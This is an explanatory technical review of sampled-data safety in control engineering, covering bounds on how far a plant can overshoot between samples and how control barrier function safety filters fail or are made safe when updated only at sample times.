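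For a plant like the servo there is a better bound. A system is contracting at rate ζ if any two of its trajectories under the same input approach each other at least as fast as e^(−ζt). A trajectory and a copy of it that starts a moment later are two such trajectories. The speed therefore also falls at least as fast as e^(−ζt), and the distance moved is at most

v₀ (1 − e^(−ζT)) / ζ.

The distance the state moves between two samples never exceeds v₀/ζ, however long the sampling period. For the servo, ζ is 100 per second and the bound is 10 mm, and the servo moves that full distance. *Sampled-data Systems* (2025) uses the factor (1 − e^(−ζT))/ζ in a stability proof for predictive controllers.

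### A limit on the second derivative

A vehicle that is safe at both readings but not in between has to turn round, and it can only do so as fast as its acceleration allows. Suppose that ḧ, the second derivative of h along the trajectory, is at most M. Let c(t) be the straight line from h(0) to h(T), and define

g(t) = h(t) − c(t) + (M/2) t(T − t).

The last term is a parabola that is zero at both ends of the period and has second derivative −M. So g is zero at both ends too, and g̈ = ḧ − M ≤ 0. A function with this property is concave, and a concave function that is zero at two points cannot be negative between them. Therefore

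h(t) ≥ c(t) − (M/2) t(T − t).

If both readings are safe, c(t) is never negative. The product t(T − t) is largest in the middle of the period, where it equals T²/4, so

h(t) ≥ −MT²/8.

The cart reaches this limit. With M = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, MT²/8 is 0.25 m. The cart was at 0.1 m at both samples and fell to −0.15 m between them.

Numerical analysts know this bound as the error of linear interpolation. *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (2015) gives the exact error of a chord between a and b as −½f″(ξ)(x − a)(b − x), for some ξ between them. The factor of one eighth follows as above. A computer-assisted proof about fluid equations, *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations* (2023), uses the bound to control a function between grid points.

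For the vehicle and the straight line, M is 5 m/s². The greatest possible overshoot is then:

| Sampling period | From the start sample and speed | From both ends and speed | From both ends and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m | 5 m | 0.625 m |
| 0.1 s | 1 m | 0.5 m | 6.25 mm |
| 0.01 s | 0.1 m | 0.05 m | 0.0625 mm |

Sampling ten times as often reduces the last column a hundredfold but the other two only tenfold.

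M depends on h as well as on the vehicle. If the forbidden area is a circle instead of everything beyond a line, the vehicle's distance from it changes at a varying rate even when the vehicle drives straight past. At a distance ρ from the centre, a sideways speed s adds s²/ρ to ḧ. At the edge of a circle with a radius of 5 m, a sideways speed of 10 m/s adds 20 m/s². M rises to about 25 m/s², and the possible overshoot at T = 0.1 s is 31 mm, about five times the 6 mm calculated from the vehicle's acceleration alone.

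### What a controller can use before it acts

At a sample, the controller knows the present state but not the next one. It can use any bound that starts from the present state, and with a second derivative of at least −M this is

h(t) ≥ h(0) + ḣ(0)t − Mt²/2.

A vehicle approaching the line at 1 m/s needs a clearance of 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 m to guarantee that it will not cross within 0.1 s. A bound based only on the vehicle's top speed would require 1 m. Breeden and colleagues, and later *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, base safety filters on this inequality.

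Only negative values of ḧ reduce clearance here. A braking vehicle has a positive ḧ, so the bound does not need the last term. For the T²/8 bound, only positive values matter, because h has to curve upwards to return to a safe value. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja et al., 2026) reduces the margin further by using the worst curvature near the current state instead of the worst over the whole safe set.

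More derivatives can help in the same way. *CIAO* (2020), a method for planning among moving obstacles, covers the case where the planner knows the first derivatives of the robot's position p and has a limit P on the m-th. Taylor's theorem then gives

‖p(t) − p(0)‖ ≤ Σ ‖p⁽ⁱ⁾(0)‖ tⁱ/i! + P tᵐ/m!, summed over i = 1, …, m − 1.

Obstacles also move between samples, so *CIAO* treats any space that an obstacle will occupy during the interval as occupied for the whole interval.

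A planner can also have each sample cover the half period before and after it. *An NMPC Approach using Convex Inner Approximations for Online Motion Planning* (2019) does this and derives a distance of vT/2 + aT²/8, where v is the speed limit at the samples and a is the acceleration limit at all times. For the vehicle this is 0.506 m, including 6 mm from the aT²/8 term, which allows for the vehicle going faster than v between samples.

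A controller can compute a bound from both samples in advance only if it predicts the next one. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, require the predicted h(T) to be at least VT, which guarantees safety throughout the period by the backwards argument above. The vehicle must therefore be at least 1 m clear of the line at the next sample. With a bound that uses both samples, it would be enough for the two clearances to add up to at least 1 m.

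A trajectory planner has an easier task because it chooses the state at both ends of each period. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (Shi, 2026) plans parking manoeuvres by assigning one convex, obstacle-free corridor to each period. All four corners of the car must be in the corridor at both ends of the period. Because the corridor is convex, it also contains the straight line between a corner's two positions. The corner's actual path departs from that line by at most MT²/8, so Shi shrinks the corridor by this amount. The planner recalculates M as the speed and steering change.

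Both methods predict h(T), the value at the end of the period. If the true h(T) could be lower than predicted by e, the possible overshoot grows by up to e. Shi's numerical integration has a small error of this kind, and a separate clearance buffer has to exceed it. An engineer who examines a log afterwards doesn't need a prediction. If every reading in the vehicle's log was at least 6.25 mm, the vehicle never crossed the line.

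### Checking inside the period

A model that predicts the end of a period can usually predict states within it. Suppose the controller holds its input for the whole period T but checks the predicted state at the ends of n equal parts. Each part is T/n long, so the overshoot that the checks can miss is

VT/(2n) with a speed limit, and MT²/(8n²) with a limit on the second derivative.

With ten parts, the vehicle's 0.5 m becomes 50 mm and its 6.25 mm becomes 0.0625 mm. With the speed limit alone, it takes 80 parts to get down to 6.25 mm.

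In *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show what happens without such checks. Their plant is a point mass whose position, velocity and acceleration must each stay between −10 and 10, in metres and seconds. They computed the largest control-invariant set from the exact models for periods of 0.5 s and 1.5 s. The slower controller appeared to be safe from more states than the faster one. This cannot be true, because a controller that updates every 0.5 s can always repeat its input three times. The calculation for the slower controller missed violations at 0.5 s and 1 s because it checked the constraints only every 1.5 s. When they started the mass in one of the extra states and applied the inputs that the slower model allowed, the mass violated the constraints.

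Schutz and colleagues' remedy is to use the fast model, hold the input for several steps and require every step to be safe. Holding the input for longer can then only shrink the safe set or leave it unchanged. By the T²/8 rule, the mass could still pass its position limit by 0.31 m between the half-second checks, compared with 2.8 m with checks only every 1.5 s. They also give a robust version that adds a disturbance to account for modelling and discretisation errors, and they describe it as covering all times. But they define those errors at the steps, so the motion between steps still needs an allowance, such as the 0.31 m.

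Dividing the path into equal parts wastes computation where the system is far from any obstacle. Lee and Kim therefore start with long segments and halve only those that fail their test. They exempt segments below a minimum length, which keeps the program fast but leaves those segments without a certificate. *Continuous Collision Detection for a Robotic Arm* (2019) uses the clearance to choose the step. If two bodies are a distance d apart at some instant and approach each other at no more than V, they cannot touch within d/V seconds before or after it. The algorithm marks this interval as safe, picks an instant not yet covered, and repeats until it has covered the whole path or found a collision. At 10 m/s, one check covers 0.6 s when the clearance is 3 m, and less when an obstacle is nearer.

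### Linear plants with a held input

For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu, the matrix-exponential formula from the first section gives the state at any moment of the period. If h is linear in the state, say h = b − cᵀx, its second derivative is also available in closed form. Differentiating with u constant gives

ḧ(t) = −cᵀA e^(At) (Ax(0) + Bu).

We can therefore divide the period into n short steps of length δ = T/n and use Mδ²/8 to bound the remaining error within each step. The formula's two matrices, e^(Aδ) and the integral of e^(As) from 0 to δ, are the same for every step, so a computer needs to calculate them only once.

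The mass on the spring from the previous section was sampled once per oscillation, every second, and each reading was zero while it swung 1 m to each side. Its acceleration is at most 39.5 m/s². With the readings alone, the T²/8 bound limits the swing to 4.9 m, which is true but not very useful. If the position is calculated at ten steps of 0.1 s, the largest value is 0.951 m and the allowance between steps is 0.049 m, so the peak lies between 0.951 m and 1.0004 m. A hundred steps would reduce the allowance to half a millimetre.

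The cart's distance from the line is quadratic in t, so the steps are unnecessary. It is enough to check the distance at the two ends of the period and at the turning point, t = −ḣ(0)/ḧ, if that falls within the period.

A computer has to cut off the series for e^(Aδ) somewhere, and this error is easy to bound as well. If the last term it keeps is (Aδ)ᴺ/N!, the norm of the rest is at most

(‖A‖δ)ᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)! · 1/(1 − ε), where ε = ‖A‖δ/(N + 2) must be less than 1.

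*A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) uses a bound of this type and tightens the constraints to match. For the spring with steps of 0.1 s, the rest is below 10⁻⁷ for N = 20.

### Where the bounds fail

An impact changes the velocity instantly, so no finite M exists. If a wall stands 0.5 m beyond the vehicle's line, the vehicle can cross the line at 10 m/s at one reading, bounce off the wall without losing speed and be back on the line at the next reading. It has not braked or accelerated apart from the impact, yet it has overshot by 0.5 m instead of 6.25 mm. This overshoot is still within the speed bound.

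A mode switch, such as when a tyre loses its grip, replaces one set of dynamics with another. The T²/8 bound still holds if the velocity does not jump and M covers both modes. But f may jump at the switch, in which case it has no Lipschitz constant. A trajectory calculated from the first mode's matrix exponential is wrong from the switch onwards.

Disturbances can change at any time, even though the controller's input cannot. They are easy to include in a speed bound. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) adds a term for the largest disturbance to the speed limit, and adds the measurement error once because the controller does not know the exact state at the start of the period. Including disturbances in a second-derivative bound is harder. A gust that pushes on a vehicle adds to its acceleration, so M can include it. A current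 that carries a boat changes the boat's velocity directly, and if the current can reverse abruptly, no finite M is large enough. A current of up to 0.5 m/s adds up to 25 mm to the possible overshoot at T = 0.1 s, four times the vehicle's 6.25 mm.

The constants may also be valid only in a region that the state leaves. First-order bounds can rule out a crossing with constants that hold only inside the safe set, because the state is still inside until it first crosses the boundary. If h(0) is at least VT, the state cannot reach the boundary before the period ends. The T²/8 bound also needs constants that hold outside the safe set, because it depends on how the system turns back there.

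If the forbidden circle shrinks to a radius of 0.5 m, M at its edge is 10²/0.5 + 5 = 205 m/s², which suggests an overshoot of at most 0.26 m at T = 0.1 s. But a vehicle that enters the circle at one reading and drives straight through the centre at 10 m/s leaves it at the next, having been 0.5 m deep. Near the centre s²/ρ grows without limit, so the value of M from the edge does not apply there. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions* avoids this by assuming smooth functions and a trajectory that stays in a closed, bounded set. These assumptions guarantee that a finite M exists but do not give its value. Calculating M requires finding the largest second derivative over all the states that the plant could reach during the period, including unsafe ones.

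## What goes wrong when a continuous-time safety filter is updated only at samples?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the plant. It passes on the controller's proposed input if that input is safe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Engineers often use filters with learned controllers, because then only the filter needs a safety proof. One popular type uses a control barrier function, and its proof assumes that the filter adjusts the input continuously, but a computer adjusts it only once per sampling period.

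### The condition and the quadratic program

Suppose the input enters the plant linearly, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. By the chain rule, the safety function changes at the rate

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀg(x)u.

The function h is a control barrier function if every state has an admissible input for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary h must not fall, and outside the set it must rise. A common choice is α(h) = αh with a constant α > 0, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

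Given a proposed input u_nom, the filter picks the admissible input u that minimises

‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀg(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. Computers solve such problems quickly, and in the benchmarks of *OcclusionCBF*, a plain filter of this kind took less than a millisecond per update. If the proposed input misses the condition by s and no input limits interfere, the smallest sufficient correction has size s/‖∇hᵀg‖, which is large where the input has little influence on h.

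### Why the proof needs every instant

If the condition holds throughout, then ḣ + αh is never negative, and

d/dt ( e^(αt) h ) = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0.

Hence h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0), and a system that starts safe stays safe. The proof integrates an inequality over time, so it still works if the inequality fails at isolated instants, but not if it fails over whole intervals. A sampled filter guarantees the inequality only at the sample times, which contribute nothing to the integral.

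A simple case shows what can happen in the intervals. Let a controller set a cart's velocity u directly, and let h be the distance p to a line. The condition is u ≥ −αp. If the proposed input is full speed towards the line, the filter reduces it to −αp₀, where p₀ is the distance at the sample. After a period with this velocity, the distance is

p(T) = p₀(1 − αT).

With α = 5 per second and T = 0.1 s, the cart halves its distance to the line in each period and never crosses it. With T = 0.3 s, it ends the first period past the line, at half its original distance from it. The filter keeps this cart from crossing as long as αT is at most 1. The car in the first section, which could choose any velocity v with p + Tv > 0, was just inside this limit.

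For other safe sets, no choice of α is enough. Suppose a robot must stay inside a circle of radius 1 m, and let h be 1 minus the squared distance from the centre. On the boundary, the filter accepts a velocity along the tangent because h is not changing at that instant. But the robot keeps that velocity for a whole period, so it leaves the circle. Outside, the filter adds a small inward velocity at each update. If the controller keeps proposing 1 m/s along the tangent and α is 1 per second, the robot settles about 5 mm outside the circle for T = 10 ms and about 0.5 mm for T = 1 ms.

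*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) helps explain why such errors are often small. It gives conditions under which a filtered plant with disturbances stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. One can treat the difference between the held input and the input of a continuously updated filter as a disturbance, which is small if the sampling period is short and the filter's output changes gradually with the state. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) bounds how much sampling enlarges the safe set for a filter that protects the frequency and voltage of a power grid.

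### A filter that fails at a thousand updates per second

The filter's output can change abruptly. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines states where the input has no first-order effect on h (∇hᵀg = 0). The input drops out of the condition there, so if any input satisfies it, every input does. The filter then passes on the proposed input, however bad it is, and the hold applies it for a whole sampling period.

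Such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a plant has a single input that always pushes the state in the same direction. Along a line in that direction through a bounded safe set, h is zero where the line enters and leaves the set and positive in between, so it has a maximum. If h is smooth, the input has no first-order effect on h at that maximum.

Brunke and colleagues simulated a linear model that they had fitted to quadrotor data:

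ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u.

The first state acts as a position and the second as a velocity. The safe set is an ellipse, with h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂², and α(h) = h. The input's coefficient in ḣ is −144.7x₂, which is zero whenever the velocity is zero. An input can still change the velocity there, but h depends on the square of the velocity, whose derivative is zero at that point.

The system started at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.1 and ran for 15 s with a sampling period of 1 ms. The proposed input was a constant −0.1, which takes the unfiltered system out of the safe set. With the filter, the input began to chatter (jump rapidly back and forth). It ranged from −3.20 to 2.04, and the system still left the safe set.

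A single millisecond of the proposed input does little harm. From zero velocity, it lowers h by only about 0.000013. The model's equations show how a failure can develop from this. The proposed input drives the system towards the left end of the ellipse, at x₁ ≈ −0.87, where the velocity has to reach zero. Let w be the speed towards that end. Close to it, the filter's condition becomes

ẋ₂ ≥ 0.29 − h/(8w).

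With continuous updates, h would shrink as e^(−t), w would settle near h/2.3, and the state would approach the boundary without ever reaching it. But the required acceleration depends on the ratio of h to w, so as both shrink, an ever smaller change in speed changes the required acceleration by the same amount. Once h falls below about T/3, with T in seconds, the held acceleration overshoots and the speed starts to oscillate. For T = 1 ms, this happens after about 7.6 s.

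When the oscillation carries the speed through zero, the filter passes on the full proposed input again. Each time, h drops a little, until it is negative. The condition then requires a correction proportional to |h|/w, which grows without bound as w approaches zero and changes sign with the direction of motion. This is why inputs reached 3.20 in magnitude when the controller had proposed only 0.1.

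For the robot in the circle, sampling ten times as often reduces the error to a tenth. In this simulation, it would delay the first oscillation by only 2.3 s, because h takes that long to fall by another factor of ten. Even at 100,000 updates per second, the oscillation would begin within the 15 s. The filter's sensitivity grows as the state nears the boundary, so any fixed update rate eventually becomes too slow.

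### The same filter on a quadrotor

Brunke and colleagues repeated the test on a Crazyflie 2.1, a 33 g quadrotor. They restricted it to vertical motion, with height and vertical speed as the state. The safe set was an ellipse of the same shape, with its lowest point about 0.25 m above the floor. The quadrotor hovered at about 1.25 m before the controller proposed a thrust 5% less than hovering requires. The stated sampling time was 0.167 s. The quadrotor left the safe set with and without the standard filter, and its thrust chattered when the filter was on.

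This experiment is weaker evidence about high update rates than the simulation is. Starting from zero velocity, the proposed input can lower h by about 0.03 in one 0.167 s period, about 2,000 times as much as in one period of the simulation. Brunke and colleagues note that such a long period calls for a less steep α, so that the quadrotor approaches the boundary more slowly.

They then tried three remedies in both settings. The thrust values below are relative to hovering, as a percentage of the quadrotor's weight:

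| Filter | Simulation, 1 ms | Crazyflie, 0.167 s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Chatters and leaves the safe set | Chatters between −14% and +37%, leaves the safe set |
| With a backup controller | No chatter, stays inside | Chatters between −0.16% and +2%, stays inside |
| With a rotated ellipse | No chatter, stays inside | No chatter, ends in a hover inside the rotated ellipse |
| With a straight-sided set | No chatter, stays inside | No chatter, briefly leaves the new set but not the original one |

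The first remedy adds a term to the quantity that the filter minimises:

½‖u − u_nom‖² + (r / (2‖∇hᵀg‖²)) ‖u − u_safe‖².

Here u_safe comes from a backup controller that is known to be safe, and r is a weight. As the input's influence on h shrinks, the second term grows, and the filter follows the backup controller instead of the proposed input. This needs almost no extra computation, but it requires designing a backup controller. That controller also has to return the system to states where the input affects h, or the filter will never return to the proposed input. For the Crazyflie, the backup controller applied only hovering thrust, which keeps the quadrotor safe but does not resume its task.

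The second remedy rotates the ellipse by 30 degrees, which moves the problematic states to a region where the proposed controller is harmless. The designer has to know where these states are and how the controller behaves there, and check that the rotated h is still a control barrier function. The new ellipse also contains states that the old one excluded. On the Crazyflie, it permits vertical speeds of up to 0.62 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, so the designer has to decide whether the higher speeds are acceptable.

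The third remedy replaces the ellipse with a set bounded by straight lines, seven in the simulation and five on the Crazyflie. Each line has its own linear safety function, and the input has a constant, nonzero effect on that function. The corners make this possible, since a single smooth h would again have a maximum along the input's direction. The new set has to be convex, and in the experiment it excluded a large part of the original safe set. More lines would fit the ellipse better but require more computation.

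The Crazyflie left this smaller set at a few readings before the filter brought it back, so removing the states where the filter is inactive did not restore the guarantee. It stayed within the original limits because the smaller set happened to leave enough margin. Brunke and colleagues suggest that the linear model's inaccuracy or the long sampling time may explain why it left the smaller set. Of the three remedies, they recommend the backup controller for systems with many dimensions, where finding the problematic states may take too much computation.

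### The gap in filters from 2026

Recent papers still prove safety in continuous time and then run the filter in steps. As mentioned in the first section, *OcclusionCBF* checks a predicted escape manoeuvre, which lasts up to 2 s, only at certain points and does not exclude violations between them. Its theorem also assumes that the input satisfies the constraints at every moment, but the benchmark simulations advance in steps of 0.05 s. In one step, a robot and an obstacle moving towards each other at 1 m/s each can come 10 cm closer.

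In *Exact-Safe MPPI*, Coker and Cui (2026) combine a safety filter with a planner that simulates many random input sequences and favours those that best meet its objective. They state that their safety theorem does not extend directly to a simulation with finite time steps. Shortening the step reduced the errors, and at 2 ms the executed trajectories never left the certified set. They leave a guarantee for sampled implementations to future work.

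Discrete steps can also be one of several causes of observed violations. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained teams of simulated robots and used a continuous-time safety controller to correct their actions. The controller replaces the quadratic program with a direct formula. In their six tasks, between 0.13% and 1.42% of the robots violated a constraint at some point. The paper lists four causes:

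- The simulation advances in discrete steps, each of which lets the constraint drift by an amount on the order of the step size.
- Each robot considers only its nearest neighbours.
- A robot sometimes faces more constraints than it has inputs to satisfy them with.
- Robots estimate their neighbours' states imperfectly.

Guo and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributes, so their results do not show how many violations a faster update would remove.

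### The case for simply sampling fast

Many engineers run a continuous-time filter at a high rate and consider that sufficient. Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that this has worked in many real systems, especially with short sampling periods. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) call the effect of sampling negligible, citing their own experiments.

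Liu and colleagues' quadrotor reached its goal in 261 of 300 simulated environments with 12 to 28 obstacles each, got stuck in the other 39 and never collided. It also avoided collisions in three real flights with the filter running at 250 Hz, where the lowest recorded value of h was 0.00311 m². Since h is the squared distance from the obstacle's axis minus the squared radius, and every obstacle had a radius of at least 0.3 m, the quadrotor came within about 5 mm of the limit. Liu and colleagues report about 55 mm because they take the square root of h. The actual clearance was larger than 5 mm because they had enlarged the obstacles by a safety margin before computing h.

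The flight data do support the view that sampling was harmless here. A motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's state 240 times a second. By the T²/8 rule from the previous section, h could have fallen from 0.00311 to zero between two readings only if its second derivative had exceeded 1,400 m²/s². Even with a speed of 3 m/s, an acceleration of 30 m/s² and a distance of one metre from the obstacle's axis, the second derivative is at most 78 m²/s². The readings therefore rule out a violation between them, although the paper doesn't make this calculation. This check can only be made after a flight, and it covers only three flights at a single update rate.

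Taylor and colleagues warn that very high sampling rates may excite plant dynamics that the model leaves out, so raising the rate has limits. Even a small excursion can be harmful on some plants. Albustami and colleagues point out that if a power grid's frequency moves more than 0.5 Hz from its nominal value, protective relays can disconnect equipment, which can lead to a widespread blackout.

Designers who need a guarantee before the system runs can tighten the filter's condition to cover the whole sampling period, as Breeden and colleagues do. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) does the same for plants that also have input delays.

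## What margin keeps a sampled safety filter safe at all times?

A safety filter that enforces ḣ ≥ −α(h) only at the samples can let the system become unsafe between them. Most remedies make the filter ask for more at each sample. It then looks for an input uₖ that satisfies

ḣ(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ −α(h(xₖ)) + ν,

where the margin ν depends on the sampling period T. The designer has to choose ν so that h stays at or above zero until the next sample, whichever of these inputs the filter picks. If ν does not depend on the input, the condition is still linear in u and the filter still solves a quadratic program. But a margin that is larger than necessary keeps the system away from safe states, and it may leave the filter with no admissible input at all.

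### Keeping the condition true between samples

Shaw Cortez and co-authors proposed such a margin in a paper on robotic grasping, and Breeden and colleagues restate it before improving on it. The proof requires c = ḣ + α(h) to stay nonnegative. While the input is held, c changes only because the state moves. If c changes by at most l₁ per unit of distance and the state moves by at most r during the sampling period, then c falls by at most l₁r before the next sample. Requiring c to be at least ν = l₁r at each sample therefore keeps it nonnegative between samples, so the proof for continuous updates still works.

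Shaw Cortez and co-authors bound r with an exponential, which gives

ν = l₁ (Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1).

Here Δ is the maximum speed of the state, and l₂ is the part of l₁ that comes from ḣ rather than α(h). Breeden and colleagues replace the exponential bound with ΔT, so ν = l₁ΔT. They also give a margin that doesn't use l₁, which is the largest drop in c from any safe state to any state the plant can reach from it within one period. This margin never exceeds l₁ΔT.

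A designer can compute each margin once, for the worst case over the whole safe set, or let the filter recompute it at every sample for the states within reach. Breeden and colleagues call the first kind global and the second local. Local margins are smaller but take more computation while the system is running.

### Bounding h directly

The condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a filter that keeps it true at every instant does more than it has to. Breeden and colleagues' last method relies on the second derivative of h instead. Let η ≥ 0 be a number such that ḧ ≥ −η in every state that the plant can reach during the period. The filter requires

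ḣ(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ −(γ/T) h(xₖ) + ηT/2, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Substituting this into the earlier bound h(t) ≥ h(xₖ) + ḣ(xₖ, uₖ)t − ηt²/2 gives

h(t) ≥ (1 − γt/T) h(xₖ) + (η/2) t(T − t).

Neither term is negative for t between 0 and T, so the system stays safe for the whole period.

The margin only slightly restricts the robot in the circle from the previous section, which settled about 5 mm outside at T = 10 ms. If its speed cannot exceed 1 m/s, then η = 2 and the margin is 0.01. With γ = 1, a robot on the boundary has to head inwards at 5 mm/s. Its path over the next period is a chord of the circle, so it touches the boundary at each sample and is inside between samples.

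### Controller margin and physical margin

Breeden and colleagues measure how conservative these methods are in two ways. The controller margin is ν, the extra amount that the filter requires of ḣ. The physical margin is the largest value of h at which α(h) = ν. At this value, the filter no longer lets h decrease, whereas the plain filter lets h decrease to zero.

The two methods give physical margins that depend on T very differently, as in the case of a cart whose controller sets its velocity u directly. Let V be the cart's top speed and h = p its distance to a line. With α(h) = αh, a filter that keeps c nonnegative needs the margin αVT, because p can shrink by VT during the period. Its condition is u ≥ −α(p − VT), so the cart stops VT from the line, whatever the value of α. With V = 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s, this distance is 10 cm. With the second-derivative method, the margin is zero, because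 ḧ = 0 while the velocity is held constant. The condition is u ≥ −γp/T, so the cart can go right up to the line.

The same difference appears in general. For a linear α, the physical margin is ν/α. A steeper α does not reduce it below VT, where V is now the greatest rate at which h can change, because l₁ grows along with α. In the second-derivative method, the slope of α is γ/T, so the physical margin is

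(ηT/2) / (γ/T) = ηT²/(2γ).

It therefore shrinks with T², while the others shrink only with T.

Breeden and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated systems. One was a wheeled robot with a top speed of 5 units per second that had to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The other was a spacecraft that had to turn an instrument while keeping it at least 36 degrees away from an object such as the sun. They capped the spacecraft's angular velocity, because without a cap its global margins would have been infinite. The global margins were:

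| Basis of the margin | Controller margin at T = 0.1, robot | Controller margin at T = 0.1, spacecraft | Physical margin at T = 0.1, robot | Physical margin at T = 0.01, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 | over 10⁴² | 420 |
| Speed limit | 570 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Reachable states | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Second derivative | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

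The controller margins are for α(h) = h in the first three rows and γ = 1 in the last. The physical margins are the lowest that any choice of α or γ could give. Reaching that minimum for the exponential bound would require an infinitely steep α.

The first figure is so large because the exponent l₂T is about 114. In effect, the formula allows for the robot moving 10⁴⁷ units in a tenth of a second, although at top speed it moves only half a unit. The speed-limit margin of 570 is also useless, because the robot can increase h by only about 5 per second. With α(h) = h, it could not meet the condition anywhere within about 565 units of the obstacle. The reachable-state margin is over 800 times smaller, which suggests that c is very steep only over very short distances. If so, the steepest slope is a poor guide to how much c can change over a whole period.

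In the simulations at T = 0.1, the filters based on the exponential bound and the speed limit turned the robot away from its target, even when the speed-limit margin was local. The spacecraft eventually drifted away from its target attitude with each of the first three global margins, but not with the local ones. When Breeden and colleagues made the robot pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, only the two filters based on the second derivative, one global and one local, got it through. This is consistent with the physical margins, since the middle of the corridor is 0.15 units from either side.

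### Adjusting the held input

Bahati and colleagues leave the filter's condition alone and change its output. If the filter proposes k(x), the controller applies

u = k(x) + (1/ε) (∇h(x)ᵀg(x))ᵀ.

The added term pushes the system in the direction in which the input raises h fastest, and a smaller ε makes the push stronger. At the sample, the push adds ‖∇hᵀg‖²/ε to ḣ. As the state moves on, the held input becomes outdated. How fast this happens depends on the speed of the state, which is at most B, and on the Lipschitz constants of k and ∇hᵀg, here L₁ and L₂. If ‖∇hᵀg‖ is at least μ near the boundary, the push outweighs the error as long as

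T < μ / (B(εL₁ + L₂)).

Then h cannot decrease on the boundary, and the system never leaves the original safe set. A stronger push does not always allow a longer period, because it also increases B.

The method keeps the system inside the original set but prevents it from using the whole set. If the cart's filter gives −αp and the push adds 1/ε, the cart stops at a distance 1/(αε) from the line. The push also acts far from the boundary, where it isn't needed.

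The proof assumes that the input affects h everywhere on the boundary. The ellipse in Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor model violates this assumption because its boundary includes states with zero velocity. The method also ignores input limits. In Bahati and colleagues' simulation of one car following another, the method kept the following car safe when the sampling was fast enough. But with the stated parameters, the push at the lead car's speed is only about 0.012 N on a 1,650 kg car, so the test shows only that the push can remove very small violations.

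### Comparing h at both ends of the period

The zero-order control barrier functions of Tan and colleagues do not use ḣ at all. As described earlier, they require the predicted value of h at the next sample to be at least VT, which covers the whole period. The full condition also limits how fast h may approach that level, and it allows h to depend on the input as well as the state:

h(xₖ₊₁, uₖ) ≥ h(xₖ, uₖ₋₁) − γ(h(xₖ, uₖ₋₁)) + δ, with δ ≥ VT.

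Here γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0 and |γ(s)| ≤ |s|. If the old value of h is nonnegative, the new one is at least δ.

Constraints on the input are common in robotics. Tan and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot on uneven ground, which tips over if the product of its speed and turning rate is too large for the slope. Speed and turning rate are both inputs, so an ordinary barrier function, which depends only on the state, cannot express this constraint. In simulation, the new filter kept the robot upright on a path where the unfiltered controller would have tipped it over.

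The condition also works when the input controls acceleration and the constraint is on position. The input then does not appear in ḣ, but it affects the position at the next sample, through the term (T²/2)u for a point mass. The filter needs an accurate prediction of that position, and any prediction error has to be added to δ.

Looking one step ahead is not always enough, though. Suppose a vehicle moves towards a line at 2 m/s, can brake at 10 m/s² and is sampled every 0.1 s, so δ is 0.2 m. With the most permissive choice, γ(s) = s, the filter lets it continue at full speed until it is 0.2 m from the line. To be at the same distance at the next sample, it would then have to brake at 40 m/s². The definition of a zero-order barrier function excludes this case because it requires every state to have a suitable input, but the designer has to check that this holds. A smaller γ makes the filter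 intervene earlier.

Tan and colleagues simulated a similar point mass that started at 2 m/s, also with T = 0.1 s. They report that it stayed safe, but this does not test the guarantee, because they set δ to 0.01 and their theorem requires at least 0.2 at that speed.

### Position limits and acceleration inputs

Another way to handle such constraints is to define a new function, ψ = ḣ + λh with λ > 0. If ψ is never negative, h stays nonnegative by the same argument as for the barrier condition. The input appears in ψ̇, so a filter can control ψ. Oruganti and colleagues used this construction in 2023 for sampled systems with disturbances and measurement errors, and based their margin on a speed limit.

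*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, from November 2025, applies a second-derivative margin to ψ. In the simplest case the filter requires

ψ̇(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ −((1 − e^(−λT))/T) ψ(xₖ) + MT/2,

where M is a bound on |ψ̈| during the period. This is Breeden and colleagues' condition with ψ in place of h and γ = 1 − e^(−λT). What the paper adds is an extension to safe sets that change over time. A robot that must reach a target by a deadline, for example, has to stay inside a circle around the target that shrinks as the deadline approaches.

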